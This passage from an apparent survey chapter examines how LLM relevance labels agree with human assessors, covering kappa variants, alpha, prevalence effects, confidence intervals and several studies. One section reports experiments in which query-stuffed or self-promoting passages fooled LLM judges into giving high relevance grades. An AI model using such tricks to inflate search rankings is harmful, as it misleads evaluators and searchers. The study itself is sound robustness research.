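| Binary kappa, grade 2 and above | 0.84 |
| Weighted kappa, weight equal to the gap in grades | 0.77 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.89 |

A kappa reported without its type can't be compared with any other kappa, because the same judges labeling the same passages could get 0.62 with one type and 0.84 with another.

No single one of these measures is the right one, because each misses something. Quadratic weights treat the steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 as equal, though only the second separates passages that answer the query from passages that don't. Binary kappa ignores the difference between a 2 and a 3, but nDCG gives more credit for a 3.

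The same judge's kappa can vary widely depending on whether it is computed on the full grades or on binary labels, and on where the binary cutoff is set. Rahmani and colleagues computed kappa against the assessors in four ways for the 42 sets of labels from the 2024 challenge. The UMBRELA prompt on GPT-4o got 0.29 on the four grades. On binary labels it got 0.42 with the cutoff at grade 1, 0.40 at grade 2 and 0.31 at grade 3. Changing the cutoff can also change which of two judges scores higher. One team combined nine prompts through a small trained classifier and got 0.40 with the cutoff at grade 1 and 0.26 at grade 2. A NIST team that added reasoning to Bing's prompt on Llama-3-8B got 0.29 and 0.34 at the same cutoffs.

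NIST's version without reasoning had a kappa of 0.0000 when only grade 3 counted as relevant. Kappa is exactly zero when one judge never uses one of the two labels. If the judge never gives a 3, it agrees with the assessors on exactly the passages that they didn't grade 3, and the imaginary pair agrees on the same share, so $P_o$ equals $P_e$. The same labels had a kappa of 0.30 when grades 2 and 3 counted as relevant, so the zero doesn't mean that the judge graded at random.

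### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa is for two judges who have both labelled everything. Krippendorff's alpha also works for three or more, and for tables with gaps, such as those that unreadable replies leave behind. It counts disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two labels that different judges gave to the same passage. $D_e$ is the average distance between any two labels, regardless of judge or passage. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. Alpha for the example is 0.62 if the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for anything else, and 0.89 if it is the squared difference in grades. To two decimals, these values equal four-grade kappa and quadratic-weighted kappa, respectively.

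Alpha also varies with the distance used, which papers often omit. Rahmani et al. report an alpha of 0.49 and a kappa of 0.29 for UMBRELA on GPT-4o, without saying which distance they used. It can't have been match-or-not, because with that distance and thousands of passages, alpha is almost identical to Scott's pi, which is never higher than kappa. The extra 0.20 must come from partial credit for near misses.

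Alpha and kappa also don't always rank judges in the same order. In that table, a Llama-3-8B judge fine-tuned on earlier TREC labels has the higher kappa (0.26 against 0.23), while a GPT-4 judge with step-by-step reasoning has the higher alpha (0.49 against 0.39). The GPT-4 judge probably missed the exact grade more often but by a smaller margin.

### When few passages are relevant

Most passages in a typical pool are irrelevant, which has a large effect on kappa. Here are two invented sets of 200 passages with binary labels.

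| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges say relevant | 50 | 5 |
| Only A says relevant | 10 | 5 |
| Only B says relevant | 30 | 15 |
| Neither says relevant | 110 | 175 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.29 |

The judges agree more often on the second set, but kappa is about half as high. A labels 5% of that set relevant and B labels 10%, so two judges labeling at random at those rates would agree on 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 86% of the passages. The real judges agree on 90%, which is 4 of the 14 points possible above chance, so kappa is 4/14, or about 0.29.

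Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, or the first paradox of kappa. Xie (2013) traces its fame to two 1990 papers by Feinstein and Cicchetti. Kappa can even be negative. If two judges each call 5 of 200 passages relevant but never the same ones, raw agreement is 0.95 and kappa is −0.03. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) reports a real case from a different task, classifying the stage at which AI shopping recommendations fail. Labels for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models matched in 95.1% of 7,763 cases, but the same label accounted for about 96% of each company's cases, so chance agreement was 93.0% and kappa was only 0.29.

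Artstein and Poesio argue that the low kappa is not a defect. Reliable labellers must be able to tell the categories apart, but when one category is very common, someone who always picks it will look accurate, so the only real test is whether labellers agree on the rare one. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is very rare and both judges use it equally often, kappa is close to the share of one judge's rare labels that the other confirms.

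That fits the second set. A calls 10 passages relevant and B calls 20, but they agree on only 5 of them. Since a search system's score depends mostly on the relevant passages, a low number seems right. Agreement on the 175 passages that both call irrelevant is weak evidence of whether the two judges would score the system alike.

The stronger complaint is that kappa changes with the mix of passages, so kappas from two studies with different pools aren't comparable even if the judges are equally good. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect with data from two vets who examined dogs' eyes and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, 52 times on "yes" and once on "no", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers changed the 53 agreements to 27 "yes"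 and 26 "no" and left the 7 disagreements alone, kappa rose to 0.77.

Several replacements for kappa are supposed to be steadier. The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, PABAK, is $2P_o-1$. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) proposes AC1, which has the same form as kappa but, for binary labels, sets chance agreement to $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of passages the two judges call relevant. From the first set to the second, PABAK rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and AC1 from 0.63 to 0.88, while kappa falls from 0.57 to 0.29.

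Kappa and AC1 can also move in opposite directions on real data. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), which studies finding debt covenants in company filings rather than judging relevance, reports an example from a change in the rule for which documents to include. Kappa rose for all six pairs of systems, by 0.008 to 0.016, while AC1 fell for all six, by 0.004 to 0.009. The changes are small, but a researcher who saw only one coefficient could have reported an improvement or a decline, depending on which one.

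It seems more useful to report agreement separately for each label, as Kowalska and colleagues suggest. Positive agreement is $2a/(2a+b+c)$, where $a$ is the number of passages that both judges call relevant and $b$ and $c$ are the counts of the two kinds of disagreement. Negative agreement replaces $a$ with the number that neither calls relevant. Positive and negative agreement are 0.71 and 0.85 in the first set, and 0.33 and 0.95 in the second. Their sum minus 1 is Scott's pi (0.56 and 0.28), which is nearly equal to kappa. Kappa is low in the second set because the judges agree poorly on relevant passages. Raw agreement doesn't show this because there are so few relevant passages.

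### What leniency does to kappa

In the first set of 200, A calls 60 passages relevant and B calls 80, so they must label at least 20 passages differently. They can agree on at most 60 relevant and 120 irrelevant passages, a raw agreement of 0.90. With chance agreement at 0.54, the highest possible kappa is (0.90 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54) = 0.78. The observed kappa of 0.57 looks better compared with 0.78 than with 1.

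Judges that differ only in strictness can reach the ceiling but never pass it. Suppose a third judge, C, gives every passage in the four-by-four table one grade more than A does, stopping at 3. C never puts two passages in the opposite order from A, though it can't separate A's 2s from A's 3s. Yet A and C give the same grade to only the 10 passages that A graded 3, and four-grade kappa is −0.08, worse than chance. Binary kappa with the usual cutoff is 0.60, and quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.66. Four-grade kappa badly understates how closely C's ranking of passages matches A's, and the other two figures somewhat understate it.

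Some LLM judges call so many more passages relevant than the assessors do that their kappa can't be high. With the four-criteria method, LLaMA-3-8B called 60% of passages relevant, against the assessors' 27%. Its binary kappa can't exceed 0.40, even if it called relevant every passage that the assessors did. In *NormasTCU*, 513 of 812 query-document pairs are irrelevant according to the assessors' combined labels. GPT-5-mini, with the simpler of two prompts, marked 215 as irrelevant, so its maximum kappa is 0.35 if every grade above irrelevant counts as relevant. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 420 as irrelevant with the same prompt, and its maximum is 0.77.

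A low kappa can be a problem even when the ceiling is also low. If a developer needs grades that mean the same as the assessors' grades, leniency is an error. It is harmless only in some uses, such as comparing systems, and even then only if the judge is equally generous to every system. The ceiling does help to identify the cause of a low kappa. If kappa is far below the ceiling, the judges disagree about which passages are better, and changing a cutoff won't fix that. If kappa is close to a low ceiling, the cause is more likely a difference in leniency, and moving one judge's cutoff may be enough.

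A second paradox seems to contradict this. At the same raw agreement, two judges whose totals differ get a slightly higher kappa than two whose totals match. If the 40 disagreements in the first set were split 20 and 20 instead of 10 and 30, raw agreement would still be 0.80, but kappa would fall from 0.565 to 0.560. Unequal totals lower the maximum agreement the judges can reach, but they also slightly lower the agreement expected by chance.

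Artstein and Poesio defend the second effect with the example of two stock analysts, an optimist who mostly says "buy" and a pessimist who mostly says "sell". These two will agree less often than like-minded analysts, but when they do, there is more reason to trust their advice. The same should hold when a strict judge and a lenient one both call a passage relevant. To measure whether another labeller would reproduce the labels, Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha or pi, which count a difference in habits as disagreement.

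### Sampling balanced by grade

Researchers often choose passages so that each grade is equally common, because otherwise they would have to label thousands of irrelevant passages to find enough relevant ones. This changes how common each grade is, which also changes kappa.

The best-known kappas in this field come from a sample with equal numbers of documents for each label. The assessors' labels for TREC's 2004 Robust track cover 293,998 documents judged not relevant, 16,381 relevant and 1,031 highly relevant. Thomas and colleagues drew 1,000 of each and calculated all the kappas in their comparison of prompts on that sample. About 94% of the labelled documents in the collection are not relevant, compared with a third of those in the sample.

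To illustrate how much the difference could matter, suppose a judge correctly labels 85% of the relevant documents and 80% of the non-relevant ones. These rates are invented, but they produce a kappa close to 0.64, the best in that comparison.

| | Balanced sample | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of documents that are relevant | 67% | 5.6% |
| Raw agreement | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.54 | 0.73 |
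| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.26 |

The judge is the same in both columns, but in the collection the 20% of irrelevant documents that it wrongly accepts outnumber the truly relevant ones by more than three to one. The real drop could be larger, because highly relevant documents, presumably the easiest to recognise, make up half of the relevant documents in the sample but only 6% of those in the collection.

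Balanced sampling makes sensible use of a labelling budget and fairly tests which of two prompts is better on the sampled documents, but the resulting kappa isn't comparable with one from an ordinary pool. To estimate the pool's kappa, a researcher can weight each sampled label by the number of pool documents it represents. In the Robust sample, each irrelevant document would count about 294 times and each highly relevant one about once. A few mistakes on irrelevant documents would then change the estimate a great deal.

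### How precise is a kappa?

A kappa from a sample of passages is an estimate. The simplest formula for its standard error, for large samples, is

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{1}{1-P_e}\sqrt{\frac{P_o(1-P_o)}{N}}$$

For the table of 100 passages, this gives a standard error of 0.064. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true four-grade kappa, estimated at 0.62, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75. Near the ends of the scale, the approximation can give impossible values, such as a kappa above 1. In the veterinary study, the two vets agreed on 57 of 58 right eyes, and the interval around the kappa of 0.91 ran from 0.66 to 1.17.

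Small samples are especially unreliable for rare grades. Artstein and Poesio cite Klaus Krippendorff's rule that each category should be common enough in the sample to yield at least five agreements by chance. In the example, the expected number of chance agreements on grade 3 is 0.10 × 0.15 × 100 = 1.5, so reaching five would take about 330 passages.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes passages are independent, but passages for the same query aren't. If a judge takes a question about black bears to cover grizzlies, it will accept every grizzly passage in that pool, so a hundred disagreements may come from one decision. Kowalska and colleagues warn of the same problem with data from two eyes of one dog, where ignoring the connection makes intervals too narrow.

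The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples queries:

1. From a collection of, say, 50 queries, draw 50 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take every labelled passage of each drawn query, twice if the query was drawn twice.
3. Recompute kappa from scratch on this new set, including $P_e$.
4. Repeat a thousand times or more, and report the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results.

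A bootstrap over queries can give a much wider interval than the formula, which ignores queries. Suppose the first set of 200 passages came from ten queries with 20 passages each, and that all 30 passages that only B called relevant came from two queries that B read more broadly than A did. The formula gives an interval of 0.44 to 0.69. In the bootstrap, about 11% of the draws leave out both of those queries, and kappa in those draws is around 0.86. In about 12% of the draws, the two queries appear at least four times in total, and kappa is around 0.32 or lower. The bootstrap interval would run from roughly 0.3 or below to almost 0.9, because ten queries are too few to estimate how often B misreads one.

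Thomas and colleagues resampled documents rather than queries, and only 20 times, so their intervals of about ±0.02 are probably too narrow. In the 2024 challenge, Rahmani and colleagues had 4,423 test labels but only 25 queries. The effective sample size for judging how well a kappa would carry over to new queries is closer to 25 than to 4,423.

Work on other judging tasks already follows the rule. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), on grading answers to medical questions, resamples its 200 questions. *CoEval* (2026), on ranking language models for custom tasks, resamples whole items when several responses belong to the same item. The clinical paper also notes that its intervals account for the choice of questions but treat the raters as fixed. The same limit applies to relevance labels, so an interval from resampled queries leaves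 out the effect of the prompt's wording, which was large in Bing's tests.

### What counts as a good kappa?

Most papers attach a word to the number, and the words nearly always come from one table. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, gave the labels in the middle column, set here beside kappas from the examples above:

| Kappa | Strength of agreement | Example |
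|---|---|---|
| below 0 | poor | Judge A and the lenient judge C on four grades, −0.08 |
| 0.00–0.20 | slight | The dogs' left eyes, 0.18 |
| 0.21–0.40 | fair | The second set of 200 passages, 0.29 |
| 0.41–0.60 | moderate | The first set of 200 passages, 0.57 |
| 0.61–0.80 | substantial | The dogs' left eyes after rebalancing, 0.77 |
| 0.81–1.00 | almost perfect | The dogs' right eyes, 0.91 |

Landis and Koch called their kappa bands "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted the same patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to none. The two chose the same class for 64 of 149 patients from Winnipeg, which gives a kappa of 0.208. That value falls between the top of the "slight" band (0.20) and the bottom of the "fair" band (0.21).

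Artstein and Poesio report that computational linguists long followed a stricter convention from content analysis, in which 0.8 is good and 0.67 to 0.8 allows tentative conclusions. By that convention, a "substantial" 0.62 doesn't support even tentative conclusions. Krippendorff, the source of the convention, later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio describe choosing a threshold as "little more than a black art".

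The bands also don't account for the type of kappa, which is a further objection to using them for relevance labels. The 100 passages at the start show "substantial" agreement on the four grades and "almost perfect" agreement with quadratic weights. *NormasTCU* applies the bands to quadratic-weighted kappas on a three-grade scale, which is fine as a convention, but its "moderate" isn't comparable to "moderate" in a paper that used exact grades. Prevalence causes the same confusion, since the invented judge in the Robust example has "substantial" agreement on the balanced sample and "fair" agreement on the collection the sample came from.

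How far the judges are from perfect agreement and the effects of their disagreements matter more than whether kappa is statistically significant. With thousands of passages, almost any kappa above zero is significantly better than chance, and Cohen wrote in 1960 that knowing this much "is trivial".

How high kappa needs to be depends on how the labels will be used, according to *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics teaching page. A developer who trains a ranker on the labels has reason to check whether the errors follow a pattern, which kappa doesn't show. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which a model trained on very noisy labels still did well, as long as the errors had no pattern. Labels with high agreement could do more damage if the few disagreements followed a pattern that the model could learn. For example, a judge that accepts any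 passage that repeats the query's words might have a fairly high kappa, but a ranker trained on its labels would learn to look for those words.

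## How closely do LLM labels match those of human assessors?

Two people who label the same passages often disagree, so an LLM's agreement with one assessor means little unless we know how closely a second assessor would agree with the first.

### How far assessors agree with each other

In the classic measurement of agreement between human assessors, Ellen Voorhees of NIST collected labels from three people for each of 50 TREC-4 topics. She calculated their overlap, the number of documents that all the compared assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. According to *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), her overlaps ranged from 0.30 to 0.49, so the assessors disagreed about more than half of the documents that at least one of them had called relevant. The EIREX organisers used students as assessors and got a similar overlap of 0.42, with an average kappa of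 0.42.

Most other studies report only kappa. Thomas and colleagues collected some older figures to compare with their own, as did Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*. Newer figures come from specialist collections of engineering documents (*BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy*, 2026), Brazilian government norms (*NormasTCU*), and oil-drilling reports (Correia, Bell and colleagues, 2025, *Analysis of Automated Document Relevance Annotation for Information Retrieval*).

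| Collection | Who labelled | Type of kappa | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-6 | Two groups of trained assessors | binary | 0.52 |
| OHSUMED (medical literature) | Assessors with task expertise | binary | 0.41 |
| 120 documents from Robust 2004 | Workers in a controlled lab | graded | 0.58 |
| The same 120 documents | Crowd workers | graded | 0.24–0.52 |
| Engineering documents | One expert, two trained raters | three-grade | 0.36–0.51 |
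| The same engineering documents | The same three people | quadratic-weighted | 0.49–0.69 |
| NormasTCU | Four experts | quadratic-weighted | 0.55–0.73 |
| Drilling reports | Two experts | binary, grade 1 and above | 0.70 |

Even on a single scale, these figures leave a wide range for "human-level" agreement. Agreement between people can also vary within one project. TREC's 2022 track on search across languages had a second NIST assessor relabel the pools for 12 Chinese, 8 Persian and 8 Russian topics. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) reports that, when neighbouring grades counted as a match, agreement was substantial for Chinese, moderate for Russian and fair for Persian. Individual assessors can be inconsistent too. In a study that Thomas and colleagues cite, assessors who saw a document a second time repeated their first label only 52% of the time.

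A judge can agree with an assessor more often than two assessors agree with each other, though agreement between assessors is often called a ceiling for judges. If two assessors each give the correct binary label 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree with each other on 82% of passages, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%. A judge can also exceed the agreement between assessors by learning one person's habits. Correia and colleagues trained a small classifier on one drilling expert's labels. On reports it hadn't trained on, its kappa was 0.79 with that expert and 0.67 with a second expert, compared with 0.70 between the two experts.

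### What models reach

In 2023, Faggioli and colleagues measured binary kappas of 0.26 to 0.40 between early chatbots and TREC assessors. Later that year, Thomas and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.64, and 0.72 after paraphrasing the prompt. Six of their 32 prompts beat the 0.58 that lab workers had reached, and they concluded that, with some prompts, models already matched human quality on the collection they tested.

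The model's kappas come from binary labels on a sample with equal numbers of documents per grade, while Alaofi and colleagues describe the lab workers' figure as graded agreement. The binary labels and the balanced sample both tend to raise the model's score in this comparison.

The table below lists results for individual judges. The rows for GPT-4o and LLaMA-3-70B are calculated from the accuracy and the share of relevant labels that Alaofi and colleagues published. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, 2026) tests Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that picks from a fixed list of options instead of writing text. The paper includes the full tables of counts, from which the unweighted kappas can be calculated.

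| Judge | Collection | Type of kappa | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's in-house GPT-4 | Robust 2004, balanced sample | binary | 0.20–0.72 |
| GPT-4o | Deep Learning 2021 and 2022 | binary | 0.52–0.54 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | Deep Learning 2021 and 2022 | binary | 0.34–0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Deep Learning 2019 / 2020 | binary | 0.46 / 0.36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Deep Learning 2019 / 2020 | four-grade | 0.20 / 0.19 |
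| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Drilling reports | binary, grade 1 and above | 0.14–0.40 |
| Jev | NormasTCU | quadratic-weighted | 0.52 |
| Jev | NormasTCU | three-grade | 0.30 |
| Jev | Ulysses-RFCorpus (legislative proposals) | quadratic-weighted | 0.65 |
| Jev | Ulysses-RFCorpus | three-grade | 0.45 |

The Gemini rows come from Balog and colleagues. Fernandes and Pereira also report quadratic-weighted kappas of 0.68 and 0.82 for Jev on two more collections, but language models produced the reference labels there, so those figures mostly measure agreement between models.

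Most claims that LLM judges agree with people as well as people agree with each other take the figure for human agreement from another collection. When both figures come from the same documents, LLM judges have done worse. The two drilling experts had a kappa of 0.70 with each other, and no GPT-4o configuration got above 0.40 with either of them. On NormasTCU, kappas were 0.55 to 0.73 between people and 0.32 to 0.53 between models and people. Both collections are specialised and neither is in the everyday English of web search, so the gap may be smaller for web search.

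### Lenient or strict?

Alaofi and colleagues had nine models label 4,222 passages from the 2021 and 2022 Deep Learning tracks. NIST's assessors had judged 33% of these passages relevant. The table shows results for five of the larger models, using a short prompt that gives only TREC's scale, the query and the passage. The kappas are calculated as before.

| Judge | Passages called relevant | "Relevant" labels that were right | "Not relevant" labels that were right | Binary kappa |
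|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 69% | 84% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 56% | 92% | 0.47 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 49% | 92% | 0.37 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 63% | 49% | 94% | 0.38 |
| Command-R+ | 84% | 39% | 98% | 0.17 |

Four of the five LLM judges are more lenient than the human assessors, and three of those four are wrong more than half the time when they label a passage relevant. The fifth, GPT-4o, labels about as many passages relevant as the assessors do. The prompt also affects leniency. When GPT-4 had to explain its reasoning first, it labelled 31% of the passages relevant, slightly fewer than the assessors did.

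Much of the leniency is at the bottom of the scale. Balog and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 4,000 passages, 1,000 of each grade, and found that it often raised a 0 to a 1 but didn't inflate the top grade. This doesn't affect binary labels with the usual cutoff, but it changes nDCG. A plain keyword search had an nDCG of 0.51 on the 2019 data with the assessors' labels and 0.71 with Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

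Bing's GPT-4 looks strict by comparison. On the balanced sample from Robust 2004, it labelled 44% of documents not relevant, while the assessors labelled 33% not relevant. The assessors agreed with 94% of its "relevant" labels, and Thomas and colleagues called those labels reliable.

The mix of documents in the sample explains much of this, just as it affects kappa. The reported figures imply that the model accepted about 79% of the relevant documents and 10% of the non-relevant ones. At those rates, it would call about 14% of the full collection relevant, two and a half times as many as the assessors did. The same judge thus accepts fewer documents than the assessors in the sample but would accept more in the full collection, so the share of passages a judge accepts is a poor measure of its strictness unless the mix of passages is known.

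### Right for the right reason

A judge can label a document correctly despite misreading it. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) tested for this in *LLMs as Assessors*, using two collections from INEX, a research initiative that ran retrieval evaluations on Wikipedia articles in 2009 and 2010. INEX's assessors had highlighted all the relevant text in each article and nothing else. An article with any highlighting counts as relevant.

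In the first test, three models were given the query, its description and its narrative, and answered yes or no on whether each whole article was relevant. Saha and colleagues used all the relevant articles for 120 queries and added non-relevant ones from three ranges of a merged search ranking. Each cell gives the 2009 and 2010 results.

| Judge | Relevant articles accepted | Non-relevant articles rejected, ranks 1–100 | Non-relevant articles rejected, ranks 700–800 |
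|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% / 94% | 30% / 30% | 48% / 46% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61% / 72% | 78% / 80% | 88% / 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% / 64% | 81% / 83% | 90% / 90% |

Llama-3.1-8B labelled nearly every article relevant, including most of the non-relevant articles near the top of the ranking. The two GPT models missed between 28% and 43% of the relevant articles. Saha and colleagues conclude that larger, more modern models are too conservative.

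The evidence for that generalisation is thin. Both strict models are "mini" versions, and the stricter one, GPT-4o-mini, came out in the same month as Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.1, which is newer than all three, is lenient on web passages, as described below. The assessors' threshold for relevance may matter more than the model's age. INEX counted an article as relevant if one sentence in it was useful, and Robust 2004 counted any document with information that could go into a report. The Deep Learning tracks require a passage to contain some answer. A judge with a fixed threshold in between would look strict on INEX and Robust 2004 and lenient on the Deep Learning tracks. No one has tested this explanation directly.

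The second test asked the models to copy out the relevant text. The prompt contained six worked examples, each with a query, an article and the text that the assessors had highlighted. Saha and colleagues matched the output to the article character by character and calculated two figures:

- precision: the share of the model's selection that the assessors had also highlighted
- recall: the share of the assessors' highlighting that the model had found

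With short articles as examples, GPT-4.1-mini had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.72 on the 2009 articles. Llama-3.1-8B had nearly as high a recall (0.67 to 0.71) with its two better sets of examples, but mostly because it selected too much text. Copying the whole article would give a recall of 1, and with one of those sets, Llama copied more than half of the article in 81% of cases.

Both models performed poorly when the relevant text was a small part of a long article or was scattered over several places. GPT-4.1-mini's precision was 0.62 on articles with one relevant stretch and 0.50 on articles with several. It occasionally replied that an article contained no relevant information, although every article in this test contained some. With one set of examples, it did this for 340 of the 4,858 articles from 2009.

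Saha and colleagues then tested GPT-4o-mini on the articles where both models had failed with every set of examples. Its precision was 0.19 to 0.25 on the 2009 articles, against less than 0.08 for the other two models. They credit stronger reasoning, but they chose these articles because the other two models did badly on them, so almost any third model would have looked better. Changing the examples had a clearer effect. Precision rose from 0.25 to 0.34 when the examples came from queries whose relevant text made up only a small part of each article.

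It is hard to say whether a precision of 0.62 is poor, because there is little information on how closely two INEX assessors would have agreed on what to highlight. The study's question is also only partly answered, because the models extracted text from all the relevant articles, including those they had rejected in the first test, and the results don't show whether they selected text better from the articles they had judged correctly.

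### Passages that repeat the query

Alaofi and colleagues read through the disagreements between large models and assessors and noticed that many wrongly accepted passages contained words from the query without answering the query. Passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected.

This correlation could have other causes, so they ran an experiment. They made nonsense passages from 100 random words in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English, and inserted the query at a random place. In a second version, they scattered the query's words through the passage. They repeated both versions with real passages that NIST and the model had both judged non-relevant, and all of the resulting passages should get a 0.

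GPT-4 with the short prompt gave the top grade to about a quarter of the nonsense passages that contained the whole query. It made fewer errors with the two longer prompts, and when the query's words were scattered through the passage. All the models made more errors with the real passages, but GPT-4 mostly gave these a 1. This is less serious than it seems, because the passages came from search results for the same query, and a 1 only means that a passage "seems related", which doesn't count as relevant under the usual cutoff.

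GPT-4o was highly resistant, especially to the nonsense passages. Most models also resisted a cruder trick, in which the passage began by stating that it was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. When the rest of the passage was nonsense, this trick worked on only one of the larger models, Command-R+.

Kappa only partly predicted these failures. Across all combinations of model and prompt, its correlation with the average error in the keyword tests was −0.68, so judges with a higher kappa tended to be harder to fool. However, the short prompt did well on kappa and was the easiest to exploit. This weakness matters most when someone has a reason to exploit the judge, such as a website owner who wants a higher ranking, or when a developer trains a ranker on the labels.

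The insertion test doesn't show whether current models still do this, because the newest model it included was GPT-4o from May 2024. Saha and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They compared Llama-3.1-8B's relevance estimates with scores from BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, on highly ranked non-relevant articles. The rank correlation was only 0.26 for 2009 and 0.28 for 2010, which they took as contrary to Alaofi and colleagues' finding. But articles near the top of a search ranking probably all match the query's words fairly well, which leaves little variation for a correlation to detect. Llama-3.1-8B is also only slightly newer than GPT-4o.

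The other evidence, on GPT-5.1, suggests that the weakness is now rarer but hasn't gone away. For the query "lps laws definition", the model gave the top grade to two passages about lipopolysaccharides, bacterial molecules also abbreviated LPS that have nothing to do with laws.

### When the assessor is wrong

In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, a paper from a student workshop at the ACL conference, Benescu and de Jong (2026) argue that many disagreements counted as model errors are the assessors' own mistakes. They had GPT-5.1 label 9,260 passages from the 2019 Deep Learning track twice, first with reasoning off and then with reasoning on, which makes the model write out intermediate steps before it answers.

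The assessors' average grade was 0.79. GPT-5.1 averaged 1.03 without reasoning and 1.23 with it. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b also gave higher grades with reasoning. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1 gave a 3 to 94 passages that the assessor had graded 0, twice as many as without it. Benescu and de Jong read these passages and judged the assessor wrong in 89 cases and the model wrong in 5.

Some of their examples are convincing. For a query asking for the difference between a McDouble and a double cheeseburger, the assessor gave a 0 to a passage that explains it as "One slice of cheese instead of two". For a query asking whether Charles de Gaulle airport is in the main part of Paris, a passage placing it 25 km north-east of the city also got a 0. Benescu and de Jong attribute these labels to assessors looking for passages that resembled the query instead of working out whether they answered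 it.

Other examples are weaker. For a query about the length of a flea's life cycle, they side with the model on a passage in which adults live for 7 to 10 days and lay eggs on moist soil or in soil cracks. Fleas lay their eggs on the animals they feed on, so the passage is probably about another insect, perhaps the flea beetle, a crop pest. Even if it were about fleas, the adult stage is only part of the life cycle. For "example of monotonic function", they accept a passage about a vote share that grew "monotonically" from one election to the next, which is arguably an example but hardly a dedicated and exact answer.

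These judgments are debatable, and the people who made them had a hypothesis to support and knew which label came from the model. Benescu and de Jong acknowledge that the results don't settle the question, and they suggest having trained annotators compare the two sets of labels. They also checked only one kind of disagreement, and a fair count would include passages that the assessor rated 3 and the model rated 0.

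The most serious objection is that the 89 labels would account for only about 7% of the gap between the assessors' average and GPT-5.1's, even if all of them were wrong and each should have been a 3. Correcting them would raise the assessors' average from 0.79 to about 0.82, while GPT-5.1's would still be 1.23. Most of the remaining gap comes from passages that the assessors gave a 0 and the model a 1, and nobody has checked which label was right.

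Benescu and de Jong also measured how similar each passage was to its query using embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning. The 94 disputed passages had an average similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.50 for passages the model had correctly accepted, so GPT-5.1 wasn't simply rewarding resemblance. But the five that the researchers counted as real errors, including the two about lipopolysaccharides, averaged 0.62. Five passages are too few to prove anything, but they are the kind of keyword-matching mistake Alaofi and colleagues described.

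An assessor can misread what a query meant only if someone else wrote it. Robust 2004's assessors wrote their own topics, so they could err only through carelessness or inconsistency. The Deep Learning assessors judged queries taken from search logs, which they could misread just as a model can.

Bing avoids this problem by testing labels against searcher feedback, and on that test GPT-4 did slightly better than Microsoft's own employees. The test set had about 2.5 million pairs of results, in about ten languages, in which the searcher had rated one result above the other. These ratings are a sounder standard than labels from either the model or the employees. Bing also has trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's output every week. The pattern of disagreement rarely shifts much, and when it does, Bing's investigation finds the model right as often as the assessors.

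### Searching for lesson material

Besides its topic, teachers judge a web page by criteria such as whether it suits the grade level and comes from a source they trust. In *Validating LLM-Generated Relevance Labels for Educational Resource Search*, Sebastian and Hoppe (2025) asked 12 teachers, trainee teachers and education researchers in Germany to search for lesson material and think aloud. One author turned the participants' remarks into grades from 0 to 2. Dropping the ambiguous tasks left 401 labels from seven participants.

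Sebastian and Hoppe gave several models Bing's prompt with different lists of criteria to score before the final grade. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the models and the participants. They calculated both three-grade and binary kappas but don't say which kind the table shows.

| Criteria in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | Claude | Llama-3.3-70B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's two: topic match and trustworthiness | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
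| Five broad criteria from research on teachers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Twelve detailed criteria from the same research | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Five criteria from the participants | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Ten criteria from the participants | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The generic criteria did worst for three of the four models. The five broad criteria helped every model, while the longer lists helped GPT-3.5 a great deal but made Phi-4 worse. A judge that does well on web search can therefore do badly in a specialist field with the same prompt, and a better description of what the specialists want recovers some of the loss.

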